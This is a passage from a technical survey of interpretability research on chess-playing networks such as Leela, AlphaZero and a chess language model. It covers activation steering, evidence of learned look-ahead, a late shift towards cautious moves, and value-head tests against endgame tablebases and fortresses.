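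Over 5,000 positions, with five moves sampled from each, the share of such moves rose from 40.5% to 92.0%. In the smaller model, it rose from 41.0% to 90.4%. Because the rules of chess determine exactly which moves are legal, Karvonen could check the result without relying on anyone's judgement of what the model ought to do. The experiments on AlphaZero and Leela seldom have such an exact answer.

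Karvonen's edit to delete the c2 pawn also affected the other pawns, which probes still found, but less distinctly. In the smaller model, edits worked 85.5% of the time at the fifth of eight layers but 7.7% of the time at the first, presumably because the model had not yet computed the board state by then.

Karvonen also changed player skill, a concept unrelated to the board. The direction for skill was the average activation in games between strong players minus the average in games between weak players. Adding this direction raised the larger model's score against the weakest setting of Stockfish from 69.6% to 72.3%, and subtracting it lowered the score to 11.9%.

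The gain was much larger when games began with 20 random moves. In these games, the model scored 16.7% without the skill direction and 43.2% with it, 2.6 times as much. Karvonen suggests that after a random opening the model predicts the moves of weak players, and a probe classified 99.4% of these games as low-skill. If so, the intervention restored an ability the model already had. This result is good evidence that the model uses an estimate of skill, but training a network to win by self-play does not similarly reward it for imitating weak players.

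### What can go wrong with interventions

An intervention can produce activations that no real position would cause, and the network's response may then be weak evidence of how it normally behaves. For example, copying the rook's defence to h7 produced activations indicating that the rook defended h7 while the knight still blocked its path. Karvonen found that very large pushes along the skill direction led to illegal moves and random characters. The strong pushes in AlphaZero lowered its puzzle score.

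Smaller pushes reduce this risk. Lin and colleagues varied α between −2 and 2 for 1,000 combinations of position and feature and found that a move's probability usually changed roughly in proportion. No sudden breakdown is apparent in that range. *Policy Gradient Steering* (2026), which steers a Leela network on puzzles about forks, pins and skewers, uses a rule to choose the size of the push. It first measures how much a tiny push changes the move probabilities, then scales the push so that the expected change, measured as a KL divergence, is 0.1:

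size = √(2 × 0.1 / c)

where c measures how sensitive the probabilities are to that direction. If c is 0.1, the size is about 1.4. If c is 10, it is about 0.14. This keeps the change in the output moderate, but a moderate change in the output can still come from unnatural activations. Patching from a real position is safer in this respect, though mixing parts of two positions can also create a combination the network never met in training.

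Concepts are also hard to change one at a time. McGrath and colleagues pointed out that removing a pin from a chessboard also changes material or mobility, and the same problem arises with activations. If the directions for space and mobility have a cosine similarity of 0.6, moving the activations one unit along the space direction also moves them 0.6 units along the mobility direction. A researcher can subtract the shared part, but that may remove part of the network's representation of space.

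An ablation with no effect is hard to interpret, because the network may hold copies of the information elsewhere, or later layers may work it out again from the positions of the pieces. A large effect, on the other hand, may not come from the labelled concept. For example, BT4 has a feature for the destination of its top move, and removing it would probably make that move less likely whatever the chess reasons for the move. Comparing the effect with those of ablating random directions and unrelated concepts would help rule this out.

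Another weakness is the reliance on selected examples. Lin and colleagues focus mostly on one position, in which BT4 misses a mate in one. Such positions are unusual, since BT4 fails only about 4 in 1,000 mate-in-one puzzles. Lin and colleagues also describe a few other cases, including a defensive move and a sacrifice, but we can't tell from these how often the interpretations would hold in randomly chosen positions.

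Their measurements over larger samples examine how the network separates one candidate move from another. The 100 most influential features for the best move and those for the second-best overlapped by about 7%, compared with 0.2% for features picked at random. When the network strongly preferred one move, the overlap was under 2%. This suggests that much of the computation is specific to a move, but it doesn't test whether the features' names are right.

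### The missing test of the value head

Nearly all of this evidence concerns the choice of move. Schut and colleagues state that their amplification experiment examines only the policy output, and Lin and colleagues trace only the policy network. *Policy Gradient Steering*, the ladder experiments in Leela Zero and the tests of concept use in Hex all score the move chosen. Karvonen's language models have no value head. None of these studies changes a concept inside a network and reports the effect on its estimate of who is winning, and published tests of that kind seem to be rare at best.

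Zhou and colleagues did record changes in KataGo's estimate, but they removed stones from the board instead of changing a concept inside the network.

Findings about the policy head may not apply to the value head, because the two can disagree. Sandmann and colleagues studied puzzles that Leela's policy head gets wrong even though an intermediate layer favours the solution. Steering against concepts of safe play recovered the solution in 71.7% of them. In 97.0% of these puzzles, the value head already gave a higher chance of winning after the correct move than after the policy head's move.

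A test based only on the chosen move is also least sensitive to some of the concepts that should matter most to the value estimate. Suppose the policy head gives two moves scores of 2 and 1, which it converts into probabilities of 73% and 27%. If an extra rook adds 3 to both scores, the probabilities stay the same, but the value estimate should rise sharply. Steering along the direction for material might therefore leave the chosen move unchanged even if the value head depends heavily on material.

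The missing experiment could use a public Leela network. A researcher would train a probe for material at each layer and scale its direction so that adding it once raises the probe's reading by one pawn. The next step would be to add three pawns' worth to the activations in thousands of level positions and record the change in the win, draw and loss probabilities. For comparison, the researcher would also add random directions of the same length and, separately, put a real extra knight on the board. With invented figures, the average change in the value estimate might be:

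| Change | If the value head depends on this direction | If the direction is only readable |
|---|---|---|
| Add the material direction, worth three pawns | +0.55 | 0 |
| Add a random direction of the same length | 0 | 0 |
| Put a real extra knight on the board | +0.60 | +0.60 |

In the right-hand column the knight still raises the estimate, but it does so through other activations.

The experiment would have to cover several layers. If the researcher changed an early layer, the network might undo the change by recomputing material from the pieces on the board. By the last shared layer, the network may already have combined material with everything else, so steering along a direction that affected the output earlier might no longer have any effect. The direction for material in that last layer would also overlap with the direction for winning, because the side with more material usually wins.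 Steering along it could therefore raise the value estimate even if the network had never used material to compute that estimate. The researcher could reduce this problem by training the probe on positions chosen so that material and the value estimate are uncorrelated.

The sparse features of Lin and colleagues offer another way to run the test. Their method measures how much each feature changes the probability of a move, and replacing that probability with the value estimate would give

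effect on value = v(after steering) − v(before steering)

A natural first test would be to remove the features for predicted values above 0.8 and below −0.8 and check whether the value estimate moves towards zero. A researcher could then work backwards to find which earlier features they depend on. If a feature for the opposing rook's defences changed the mating move's probability but not the value estimate, the network would be using it to choose a move but not to judge the position.

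## Whether evaluations come from features or from looking ahead

Material, mobility and king safety describe a position as it stands. If a network also calculates what would happen after a sacrifice, no list of such static concepts can fully explain its evaluation. Two positions could score nearly the same on every static concept and still get very different evaluations. Earlier results hint at this. AlphaZero's probe scores for mate threats kept rising through the later blocks, and the probe for Stockfish's total score had its largest errors in the middle of queen exchanges.

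Features and look-ahead can overlap. "White can force mate in two" is either true or false of every position, so it counts as a concept even though it describes future moves. The difference is whether the network gets the answer by representing the moves and their consequences or by recognising an arrangement of pieces that usually leads to mate.

### Future moves inside Leela

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner and colleagues studied Leela's policy head, without search, on puzzles with a single winning line. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black must take it with a pawn, and White mates by moving a rook to h4. They call the rook move the third move because they count each side's moves separately. A network that looked ahead would have to represent the rook's arrival on h4 before choosing the knight move.

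The researchers started from 900,000 Lichess puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a much smaller network did not. This selection favours positions where looking ahead should matter, so the results don't show how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary play.

For activation patching, the researchers made a slightly altered version of each puzzle by adding or removing a pawn or moving a piece. They kept changes that ruined the best move according to Leela's evaluation but hardly affected the small network. Such changes should affect a calculation but not a simple rule of thumb. They then copied activations from the altered position into the original, one square at a time, and measured the fall in the log odds of the correct move, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the move's probability.

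At layer 10, replacing the activations on the third move's destination square lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a move's probability from 50% to 13%. Replacing those on the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the first move's destination, lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to reduce 50% to 37%. In the example, what Leela stores on h4 therefore strongly affects whether it plays the knight to g6, although the rook has not yet moved.

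Information about the third move also has to reach the part of the network that chooses the first. Each layer has 24 attention heads, components that carry information between squares, and each head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights, one for every ordered pair of squares. In head 12 of layer 12, the weight that carries information from the third move's destination to the first move's destination was the largest in 29.8% of puzzles. Setting this weight to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, enough to reduce a move's probability from 50% to 18%. This had a much larger effect than zeroing the other 4,095 weights together. In most puzzles the drop was smaller than 1.5, so the information must also travel through Leela by other routes.

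Jenner and colleagues also found 78 heads, out of 360, whose weights follow the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. They took the heads for the piece that makes the third move and blocked them from passing information out of that move's destination square. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the longer puzzles, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. Leela probably uses these heads to work out what the piece would do once it reached that square.

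Finally, they trained a probe to find the third move's destination. It gives each square y the score

score(y) = (U h(y)) · (V h(t)) + c

where h(y) is the activations on that square, h(t) those on the first move's destination, and U, V and c are what the probe learns. After layer 12, the highest-scoring square was the right one in 92% of test puzzles, compared with 15% for an untrained network. The selection helps here, because the researchers had kept only puzzles with a fairly predictable reply.

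The evidence is strongest for combinations in which the opponent's reply lands on the square the player has just moved to, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. These make up 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the puzzles they were selected from. The effects were weaker in the remaining selected puzzles. Jenner and colleagues did not test the value head, but the mechanisms they found are in the body it shares with the policy head.

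### Longer lines and competing lines

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, applied these methods to the fifth and seventh moves. Patching the fifth move's destination had some effect in most groups of puzzles. The effect was strongest when the opponent had just captured on the third move's square, and barely visible when the fourth and fifth moves landed on the same square. The effect was small for the seventh move, and a probe did only slightly better than on a random network. Cruz concludes that the seventh move, the player's fourth, is near the limit of Leela's look-ahead.

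In both studies, probes can find the opponent's reply in the activations, but patching the reply's square has no significant direct effect. This is puzzling because a plan normally depends on the reply. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may be obvious in these positions, or that suppressing the opponent's best reply does not make the first move look any worse.

Search in the usual sense also requires comparing lines. Cruz found 609 puzzles in which Leela split its probability between two first moves, each with its own follow-up. Patching the third move's square in one line often raised the odds of the other line's first move, as expected if the two lines were competing. The samples are small, with 36 to 111 puzzles in each reported group, and in at least half of the puzzles the two moves were not evenly matched initially.

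Cruz cannot say whether this is planning or sophisticated pattern matching. A detector for "a knight can reach g6 and a rook can reach h4" would link the same two squares without working through any moves. Some heads also seem specialised. Head 12 of layer 12 matters more when the line ends in mate, and head 17 of the same layer matters more when it doesn't, whereas a conventional search treats both kinds of line alike. But the same heads respond to similar patterns at the third, fifth and seventh moves, which suggests the network has learned something more general than memorised combinations.

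In *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models*, Razlighi, Mahdavi Amiri and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator to mark the best move on a picture of the board. It found the right move in 56.0% of new puzzles, while copying the move from the most similar training position worked in 18.6%. In one puzzle, adding a bishop turned a mate in three into a mate in one, and the model switched to the new move. But across many such single-piece changes, it found the new best move only 39.5% of the time. A network can evidently choose moves whose point comes later without any external search, but its answers alone don't show whether it represents the later moves.

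### Why deeper computation is not the same as looking ahead

One might hope to detect look-ahead from how deep in the network a decision takes shape. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* measured this in Maia-3, the network that imitates human players of a chosen rating. The study removed each attention head in turn, recorded how much a move's score changed, and computed

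depth = Σ (layer × effect) / Σ effect

If heads in layers 2, 5 and 7 have effects of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the depth is 3.6. If the two later effects grow to 0.5 each, the depth rises to 4.5, even though the early head's effect hasn't changed. Similarly, as Maia-3's rating input rises from 700 to 2500, the depth for knight forks (knight moves that attack king and queen at once) increases by 0.88 layers, mainly because later heads contribute more.

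This adds little to the evidence on look-ahead, because the measure shows where in the network a move is computed but not what the computation is. Quiet moves and outright blunders also shift deeper. If depth reflected the length of a calculation, mate in three should shift more than mate in one, but they shifted 0.12 and 0.15 layers more than the best alternative move, with overlapping margins of error. Sacrifices, which make sense only because of the moves that follow, showed no clear extra shift.

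### Solutions that appear and then disappear

Even real look-ahead matters only if it affects the output. Cruz noticed that head 12 of layer 12 favours the winning line even in some puzzles where Leela chooses another move. Sandmann and colleagues investigated such failures with a technique called the logit lens. At each layer, they switched off the later layers' contributions and passed the result to the policy head to get Leela's move probabilities at that point.

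In a tournament between these intermediate policies, playing strength rose unevenly. The layers run from 0 to 14.

| Policy read after | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Input | 351 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 10 | 1082 |
| Layer 12 | 1356 |
| Layer 13 | 1670 |
| Layer 14 (the normal output) | 2268 |

The middle layers may hold information that the policy head cannot yet decode, so a low rating there doesn't prove that they represent chess poorly. Still, the moves favoured at intermediate layers usually make sense. In one puzzle, Black wins by sacrificing a knight on g3 with check and then mating with a rook on h6. The policy favours queen moves at the input and captures in the early layers. At layer 9 it favours a queen check that loses the queen, and at layer 12 it favours moving the rook to h6 immediately. The knight sacrifice is the top move at layer 13, with a probability of 49%, and finishes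 at 88%.

Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle forgotten if the correct move ranks first at some layer but not in the final output. Leela's policy solves 88.6% of a general set of 10,000 puzzles, and the figures they report imply that about 450 of the rest are forgotten. They also gathered 8,648 forgotten puzzles from a much larger collection of difficult ones, all of them puzzles in which Leela strongly favoured the player's later moves after the correct first move.

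Sacrifices occur in 87.3% of these puzzles, and nearly half of the winning lines end in checkmate. The correct first move is usually a check or a capture, but in 68.3% of cases the final output replaces it with a quiet move. The same effect appears in four other Leela networks.

### Whether look-ahead fails on these puzzles

Some forgetting could be due to luck. One of the 15 earlier readings may favour the correct move for a bad reason, such as the early layers' bias towards captures, and dropping it later would then be justified. But in 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the correct move still ranks first after the attention part of the last layer and loses that place only in the final feed-forward step, which processes each square separately.

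Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the look-ahead tests on forgotten puzzles. The third move's destination square again had an unusually large effect, and by their criterion look-ahead was present in 85.9% of the puzzles they could test this way. The probe found the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. Zeroing the single weight in head 12 of layer 12 again lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of cases.

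The researchers conclude that look-ahead works normally on these positions. The tests support this fairly well, but they don't show that look-ahead produced every solution that later disappeared. In puzzles where look-ahead was present and the correct move ranked first just before the last layer, cutting the attention weight being tested dropped the move from first place in 29.9% of cases. Cutting the most active other weight in the same head did so in 5.8%. Cutting the tested weight together with the corresponding weight in a second head did so in 44.4%. These figures are lower bounds on how often the solution depended on look-ahead, because the information can travel by other routes, but simpler pattern recognition may account for some of the remaining cases.

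### A late shift towards cautious chess

To find out what overrides the solutions, Sandmann and colleagues measured what kind of move each layer favours. For a concept c from Stockfish 8's formula, let c(s) be its value in the current position and c(s, m) its value after move m. The preference of layer ℓ for the concept is the expected change

Δc(ℓ) = Σ π_ℓ(m) × [c(s, m) − c(s)]

where π_ℓ(m) is the probability that layer ℓ's policy gives to move m. A position with two legal moves and invented figures, in hundredths of a pawn, shows how it works:

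| Move | Change in own king safety | Probability at layer 12 | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight sacrifice | −30 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Quiet king move | +10 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Expected change | | −18 | +2 |

The later policy favours king safety by 0.2 pawns more than the earlier one. Unlike a probe, this measure depends only on the moves a layer favours, so a layer can score highly for king safety without representing it.

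Across 10,000 positions from games between computer programs, the early and middle layers favoured moves that expose the opponent's king and create threats. The late layers increasingly favoured moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats. Sandmann and colleagues call this tendency towards cautious play a safety prior. Lin and colleagues suspected a similar pattern in another Leela network, where too much weight on defence seemed to make the network miss a mate in one.

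### Steering against caution

A shift towards caution in the late layers could simply accompany the forgetting. To test whether it is a cause, Sandmann and colleagues changed the activations on every square at one layer to

h′ = h + α × H × v

where H is the typical length of the activations at that layer and α sets the strength and sign of the push. The direction v, with length 1, is the one in which a small change most increases the final policy's preference for a concept. The researchers computed it from ordinary games, without using the puzzles.

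The best result came from weakening the network's response to the opponent's threats at layer 13, just before the last layer. To avoid overstating the gain, the researchers chose the strength, α, on half of the 10,000 puzzles and tested it on the other half, over 200 random splits. The solve rate rose from 88.6% to 92.4%, well above what random directions achieved. With α fixed at −0.5, the network solved 519 more puzzles but failed 129 that it had previously solved. The same setting recovered 71.7% of the large collection of forgotten puzzles, which the researchers had not used to choose it.

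This is good evidence that something close to caution helps to suppress the solutions. But with the push, the network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so the push does more than recover answers the network had dropped. Puzzle solutions tend to be aggressive, and a general push towards aggression would lead the network to more of them for that reason alone. The same push might well make it play worse in ordinary games.

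Sandmann and colleagues examined whether the concepts merely stand in for types of move. In 98.3% of forgotten puzzles, the solution begins with a capture, a check or a sacrifice. Concepts that were better at picking out such moves tended to steer better. But three of the four safety concepts steered clearly better than this relationship predicts, and the fourth, the player's own king safety, only slightly better.

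Steering at layer 2 to raise the preference for exposing the opponent's king brought the solve rate to 92.1%. For the forgotten puzzles that this recovered, about three quarters of the gain for the correct move arose only in the last layer. The steering therefore seems to work mainly by weakening the final override, rather than by strengthening the solution before the last layer.

The researchers do not explain how the network implements its caution. They ran causal tests on only one network. Stockfish's evaluation terms, applied one move ahead, only roughly approximate whatever that network represents.

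### What the value head and the training target favour

Leela's late layers shift towards safe moves, but two findings by Sandmann and colleagues are evidence against the idea that Leela favours safe moves for their own sake.

In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, the value head rates the position after the correct move higher than the one after the policy head's choice. The correct move is usually a sacrifice, so the value head is not simply favoring cautious moves. The researchers also ran the search used in Leela's self-play on each puzzle, with the original settings, to find the training target it would have produced for the policy head. On average, the search gave 93.1% of its visits to the correct move.

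| | Forgotten puzzles | Solved puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Value head at the puzzle position: win | 21.6% | 63.0% |
| Value head at the puzzle position: draw | 42.1% | 21.6% |
| Value head at the puzzle position: loss | 36.3% | 15.4% |
| Value head after the correct move: win | 75.6% | 88.6% |
| Weight of the correct move in the training target (mean) | 93.1% | 95.3% |
| Probability of the correct move before the last layer (median) | 26.2% | 46.9% |
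| Probability of the correct move in the final output (median) | 15.9% | 79.5% |

The network can therefore contain a sound evaluation and a move preference that conflicts with it, although the policy and value heads do not contradict each other about the same position. In the puzzle position, the value head assigns a higher probability to a loss than to a win, and it evaluates the position as winning only after the correct move is played.

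The value head's low estimate at the puzzle position, a 21.6% chance of winning, roughly matches what the network's own policy would achieve. Sandmann and colleagues averaged the value head's estimates after each legal move, weighted by the policy head's probabilities, and got 23.0%. More than half of this comes from the correct move, which the policy head gives a probability of 16.9% and after which the value head estimates a 75.7% chance of winning (0.169 × 0.757 = 0.128). Any well-trained predictor should show the same agreement, so it doesn't mean that the value head looks one move ahead.

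Self-play, however, chooses its moves by search. If the search played the correct move 93.1% of the time and then won 75.6% of those games, the chance of winning from the puzzle position would be at least 70%. By that standard, the value head is also badly wrong at the puzzle position, in the same direction as the policy head. Any look-ahead the shared body performs on these puzzles has little visible effect on the evaluation until someone plays the first move.

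The network's mistakes on forgotten puzzles come from what it learned, not from its training target. The policy before the last layer is closer to the target than the final policy is in 77.5% of forgotten puzzles, but in only 7.3% of solved ones. This comparison favours the last layer, because a puzzle counts as solved only if the final output is right. Caution that usually helps the network match its target can carry over to positions where it is a mistake. Sandmann and colleagues think the forgotten positions most likely never occurred in training, so nothing corrected the caution there.

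In actual play, search corrects most of these errors. Leela plays the correct move in 53.7% of forgotten puzzles with a budget of eight positions, 92.0% with 128, and 99.1% with 2,048. It needs less search when it takes its move probabilities from the layer before the last, reaching 75.3% with eight positions. Someone watching only the engine's moves at normal search depths would rarely notice the forgetting.

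## Whether the value estimate tracks winning: endgame tablebases and fortresses

Researchers can use endgame tablebases and fortresses to check a value network without relying on another engine's judgement. When few pieces remain, a tablebase gives the exact result under perfect play. In a fortress, the side with more material cannot break through, and a person can often prove that the game is a draw.

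### How tablebases work

A computer builds a tablebase backwards. It lists every legal position with a given set of pieces and marks each checkmate as lost for the side to move. Then it applies two rules over and over:

- A position is won if at least one legal move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent.
- A position is lost if the side to move has legal moves and all of them lead to positions that are won for the opponent.

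When the rules produce no new results, every position without a mark is a draw.

For example, suppose White has a king on g6 and a rook on a1, and Black has only a king on g8. With White to move, this is a win for White, because the rook gives checkmate on a8. If Black's king is on h8 instead and Black is to move, the position is lost for Black, because the only legal move is to g8, and the rook then mates on a8. One move earlier, with White's king on f6, Black's on h8 and White to move, the position is also a win for White, because moving the king to g6 reaches that lost position.

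Lichess' *Op1*, an article on new eight-piece tables, explains that the computer has to finish smaller endings first and, among endings of the same size, those with fewer pawns, because captures lead to positions with fewer pieces and promotions to positions with fewer pawns. There are about 4.2 × 10¹⁴ legal seven-piece positions, counting kings and pawns as pieces. *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, by revoof, reports that Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man completed the first free tables for all of them, known as the Syzygy tablebases. A full eight-piece set would be nearly 100 times as large. The new eight-piece tables cover only positions where a white pawn and a black pawn face each other on the same file. These are 1.3% of legal eight-piece positions but about half of those that occur in real games.

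Syzygy tables store each position's result and a distance that accounts for the fifty-move rule. This rule lets a player claim a draw once both sides have made 50 moves without a capture or pawn move. A position where White can force mate, but only after 60 moves without either, is therefore a draw in practice. The stored distance is the number of moves to checkmate or to the next capture or pawn move that keeps the win, since a capture or pawn move resets the count. AlphaZero played its training games under the fifty-move rule, so a fair test of a value head should use results that account for it.

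### Leela's moves in small endings

In *On the Road to Perfection?*, Haque, Wei and Müller (2022) compared Leela's moves with perfect play in three-piece and four-piece endings. They tested all of the nearly 21 million positions where the choice of move could change the result. They counted a move as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. A move that kept the win without making progress counted as correct, although Leela has a separate output for the number of moves left.

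The table shows the mistakes a strong 2021 network made, first with the policy head alone and then with a search of 400 simulations.

| Ending (each side also has a king) | Positions | Mistakes by the policy head | Mistakes with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn against nothing | 8,596 | 5 (0.06%) | 0 |
| Queen against queen | 2,055,004 | 3,075 (0.15%) | 36 |
| Queen against rook | 1,579,833 | 4,011 (0.25%) | 46 |
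| Rook against rook | 2,429,734 | 252 (0.01%) | 0 |
| Pawn against pawn | 4,733,080 | 20,884 (0.44%) | 423 |
| Pawn against queen | 4,320,585 | 6,132 (0.14%) | 13 |
| Pawn against rook | 5,514,997 | 13,227 (0.24%) | 196 |

The strong network made no mistakes with a queen or a rook against a bare king. Over all nine endings, its policy head made a mistake in about one in 430 positions, and the search in about one in 29,000. A weak network from early in the same training run made mistakes in about 10% of positions without search and 0.8% with it. The strong network without search was therefore more accurate than the weak one with search.

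Counting material could not produce results this good, because most moves in these endings capture nothing and leave the material count unchanged whether or not they keep the win. The policy head must use information about how the pieces are arranged.

Haque and colleagues measured how hard a decision is by its "decision depth", which is the number of moves to checkmate in a won position, counting each side's moves separately, or the longest checkmate that could follow a losing move in a drawn one. With search, Leela made mistakes only at high decision depths. Without search, the policy head's error rate depended more on how many tablebase positions had a given depth, and was higher at depths with fewer positions.

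Leela may do worse on unusual positions because it has seen fewer of them. A tablebase doesn't show how often a position occurs in play, because it lists each position once. Haque and colleagues did not count how often positions of each depth appeared in Leela's training games and leave that to future work.

In queen against rook endgames, the side with the queen usually wins. Only 3.4% of the tested positions were draws, and the policy head made mistakes in 2% of these, compared with 0.15% of the won positions. A network might do badly on these draws because it relies too much on material, or because it was trained on few of them.

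### What the value head does in these endings

Haque and colleagues scored moves, not value estimates. They report the value head's output only in a few case studies and list a systematic test of its accuracy as future work. In four of these cases, one can compare the value estimate after a winning move with the estimate after a move that only draws:

| Case | After a winning move | After a drawing move |
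|---|---|---|
| A queen move to g1 or a1 | 0.35 | 0.01 |
| A king move to d3 or c3 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| A king move to b5 or d6 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| A pawn move to d4 or a king move to b3 | 0.11 | 0.15 |

The value head scores the winning move higher only in the case with the queen. In the case with d3 and c3, it gives a drawn position a value of 0.91, and the search needed about 12,000 simulations to settle on a winning move. These examples come from positions where some version of Leela made a mistake, so we can't use them to estimate how often the value head is wrong.

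In a longer thesis with the same title, Haque (2021) adds samples from a five-piece ending, queen and rook against queen. Haque concludes that the policy and value heads don't always agree, and that search can do worse than the policy head alone if the value estimates are consistently wrong in the positions that follow.

Correct moves are therefore weak evidence of correct evaluations. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) reports an example from tic-tac-toe, which is small enough to check AlphaZero on every legal position. In one position, the policy head picked a winning move while the value head predicted a loss.

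A value estimate can also differ from the tablebase and still be accurate, because the network is trained to predict the result of self-play rather than perfect play. If Leela won only 35% of its self-play games after the queen move to g1 and drew the rest, 0.35 would be the right output. Finding out whether it does would require many self-play games from that position.

### Whether training included tablebase results

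If Leela learned from tablebase results, its agreement with a tablebase is weaker evidence of what a network learns from self-play. Leela's developers tried training on tablebase results in 2018, with a series of networks called test30. *TB Rescoring* (killrducky, 2018) describes the method. Volunteers' computers played the games without tablebases. The server then looked for captures and pawn moves that left five or fewer pieces, and replaced the recorded result of the preceding positions with the tablebase result.

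Suppose a capture on move 60 leaves a five-piece ending that is won for White, but White later makes a mistake and draws. Ordinary training would label the first 60 moves as a draw. The correction changes their label to a win, so the value head learns about the result of perfect play after the capture, not only the result Leela would achieve.

Haque and colleagues tested networks from a later series, T60. They describe its training as self-play and don't say whether anyone corrected the game results with tablebases. Such correction would matter a great deal for a test of the value head, because a network trained on corrected results might match the tablebase by having learned from it. It would matter less for their findings on moves, because it changes the value head's training target but not the policy head's, which is the search's visit counts. It could still help the policy head indirectly,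 since a better value head improves the search.

### A fortress

The simplest fortress has a bare king against a king, a bishop and a pawn on the edge of the board. redandblack explains in *Constructing the Fortress* that it works only if the bishop moves on the opposite colour to the pawn's promotion square. The defending king sits in the corner, and the bishop can never drive it out.

Blocked pawns can make a fortress too. In this example, White has a king on b5, a bishop on f7 and pawns on e4, f5 and g6. Black has a king on f8 and pawns on e5, f6 and g7.

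White is a bishop ahead, but the position is a draw. Each pawn is blocked by an enemy pawn. All of Black's pawns are on dark squares, and White's bishop moves only on light squares, so it can never attack them. White's king can't capture them either, because the pawn on f6 protects e5, the pawn on g7 protects f6, and Black's king protects g7. Black just moves the king back and forth. If White takes away the king's last square without giving check, the game ends in stalemate, which is also a draw.

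A static evaluation gets the fortress wrong because nearly every familiar feature favours White, who has more material, a more active king and more mobility. Search doesn't easily correct the mistake, because White can keep moving for a long time without losing anything. If the evaluation gives every position in the fortress a value of 0.8, the average of 400 of them is still 0.8. To find the draw, the search would have to follow White's play until the fifty-move rule applied or White ran out of new positions.

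Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues included this position in a test set, along with versions that have four and nine light-squared bishops. With nine, White is 27 points ahead, but the game is still a draw because none of the bishops can attack a dark square.

*Detecting Fortresses in Chess* (Guid and Bratko, 2012) proposed identifying fortresses by how an engine's evaluation changes with search depth. When White is winning, a deeper search should usually find progress and raise the evaluation, whereas in a fortress the evaluation should level off. Guid and Bratko tested 12 fortresses from an endgame manual using Rybka and Houdini, two leading engines of the time, at depths from 2 to 20 moves by either side. In all 12, the evaluation stayed almost constant from some depth onwards. In one position with a queen against a bishop, Rybka's score stayed between 6.74 and 6.80 pawns at every depth.

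The method can also help find wins in positions that look like fortresses. In another such position, White could win by sacrificing two of three remaining pawns. Rybka didn't recommend the sacrifice under its normal settings, even at depth 30. When Guid and Bratko had it calculate an exact score for every move, the sacrifice's score kept rising, and the sacrifice became the top-ranked move at depth 17.

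A flat evaluation doesn't always mean a draw. Guid and Bratko describe an older version of Rybka that, at search depths of 4 or more, gave 4.92 to every won position with king and rook against king. At depth 10, it failed to win 19 of 100 such games within 50 moves. Its evaluation correctly favoured the winning side but didn't distinguish moves that made progress from those that didn't. Rybka and Houdini used handwritten evaluation formulas, so these findings show how search behaves in a fortress, not how a network trained on game results would evaluate one.

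### AlphaZero and Penrose's positions

In 2017, the physicist Roger Penrose publicised a chess puzzle meant to show a difference between human and machine thinking. White has a king and four pawns. Black has a queen, two rooks, three bishops and five pawns, a lead of 29 points in material. But the queen and rooks are stuck behind pawns, and all three bishops move on dark squares. White draws by keeping the king on light squares.

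In *Diversifying AI*, Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023) tested engines on 53 positions, including this puzzle, another by Penrose, variations on both, and other fortresses and blocked positions. The engine's estimate after search had to come within a set distance of the correct result, where a loss counts as 0, a draw as 0.5 and a win as 1.

| Engine | Shorter search | Longer search |
|---|---|---|
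| Stockfish 8 | 30.4% | 32.2% |
| Stockfish 15 | 42.3% | 56.6% |
| Crystal 4.1, a version of Stockfish with code to detect fortresses | 54.5% | 58.5% |
| AlphaZero | 40.9% | 45.3% |

The conventional engines had 2 or 20 minutes per position, and AlphaZero had 1 million or 100 million simulations. AlphaZero's two scores also come from different networks, and the researchers trained the one used for the longer search more fully.

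These scores are worse than they look. 46 of the 53 positions are draws according to the solutions Zahavy and colleagues list, so a program that always answered "draw" would score 87%. The engines failed mainly by evaluating drawn positions as wins for one side.

Leela also has trouble with fortresses. Zahavy and colleagues describe a 2021 study by the grandmaster Hedinn Steingrimsson, who tested several Leela networks on fortresses and on versions with pieces added or removed. Even after 1 million simulations, the best network did not solve all of them. Sometimes it found the right move but misjudged the position.

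### Training AlphaZero on the puzzles

Zahavy and colleagues then trained AlphaZero with half of its self-play games starting from the puzzle positions. They gave it no solutions.

| Where the extra training games began | Tested on | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (ordinary training) | The whole set | 3.64% |
| The whole set, plus 15 other puzzles | The whole set | 96.23% |
| 36 positions chosen at random | The other 17 | 88.24% |
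| The 36 positions unrelated to Penrose's best-known puzzle | That puzzle and its 16 variations | 11.76% |

The 3.64% conflicts with the 40.9% that the paper gives elsewhere for AlphaZero with 1 million simulations. The researchers mention two tolerances for a correct answer, 0.25 and 0.1, and using a different one for each figure might explain the gap.

The improvement from training is large on either figure, so the network and search can handle these positions once AlphaZero has played them. Always answering "draw" would score about as well as AlphaZero's 88.24% on new positions. But training on fortresses probably did not simply teach it to do that, because it got only two of the 17 positions in the last row right, and 15 of them are draws. It seems to have learned particular arrangements of pieces and recognised variations of them, without acquiring a general idea of a fortress.

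The direction of AlphaZero's errors would be useful evidence, but it is unclear. Zahavy and colleagues report that before the extra training, the raw value estimate predicted a win for White in both of Penrose's puzzles. White is far behind in material in both, so a material counter would make the opposite mistake. In the best-known puzzle, however, search changed the estimate to a loss for White, and another puzzle in the paper has the same reversal. If the raw values were from the viewpoint of Black, who moves next, then the raw estimate and the search would both predict a win for Black, the side with more material.

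### Adding pieces that cannot help

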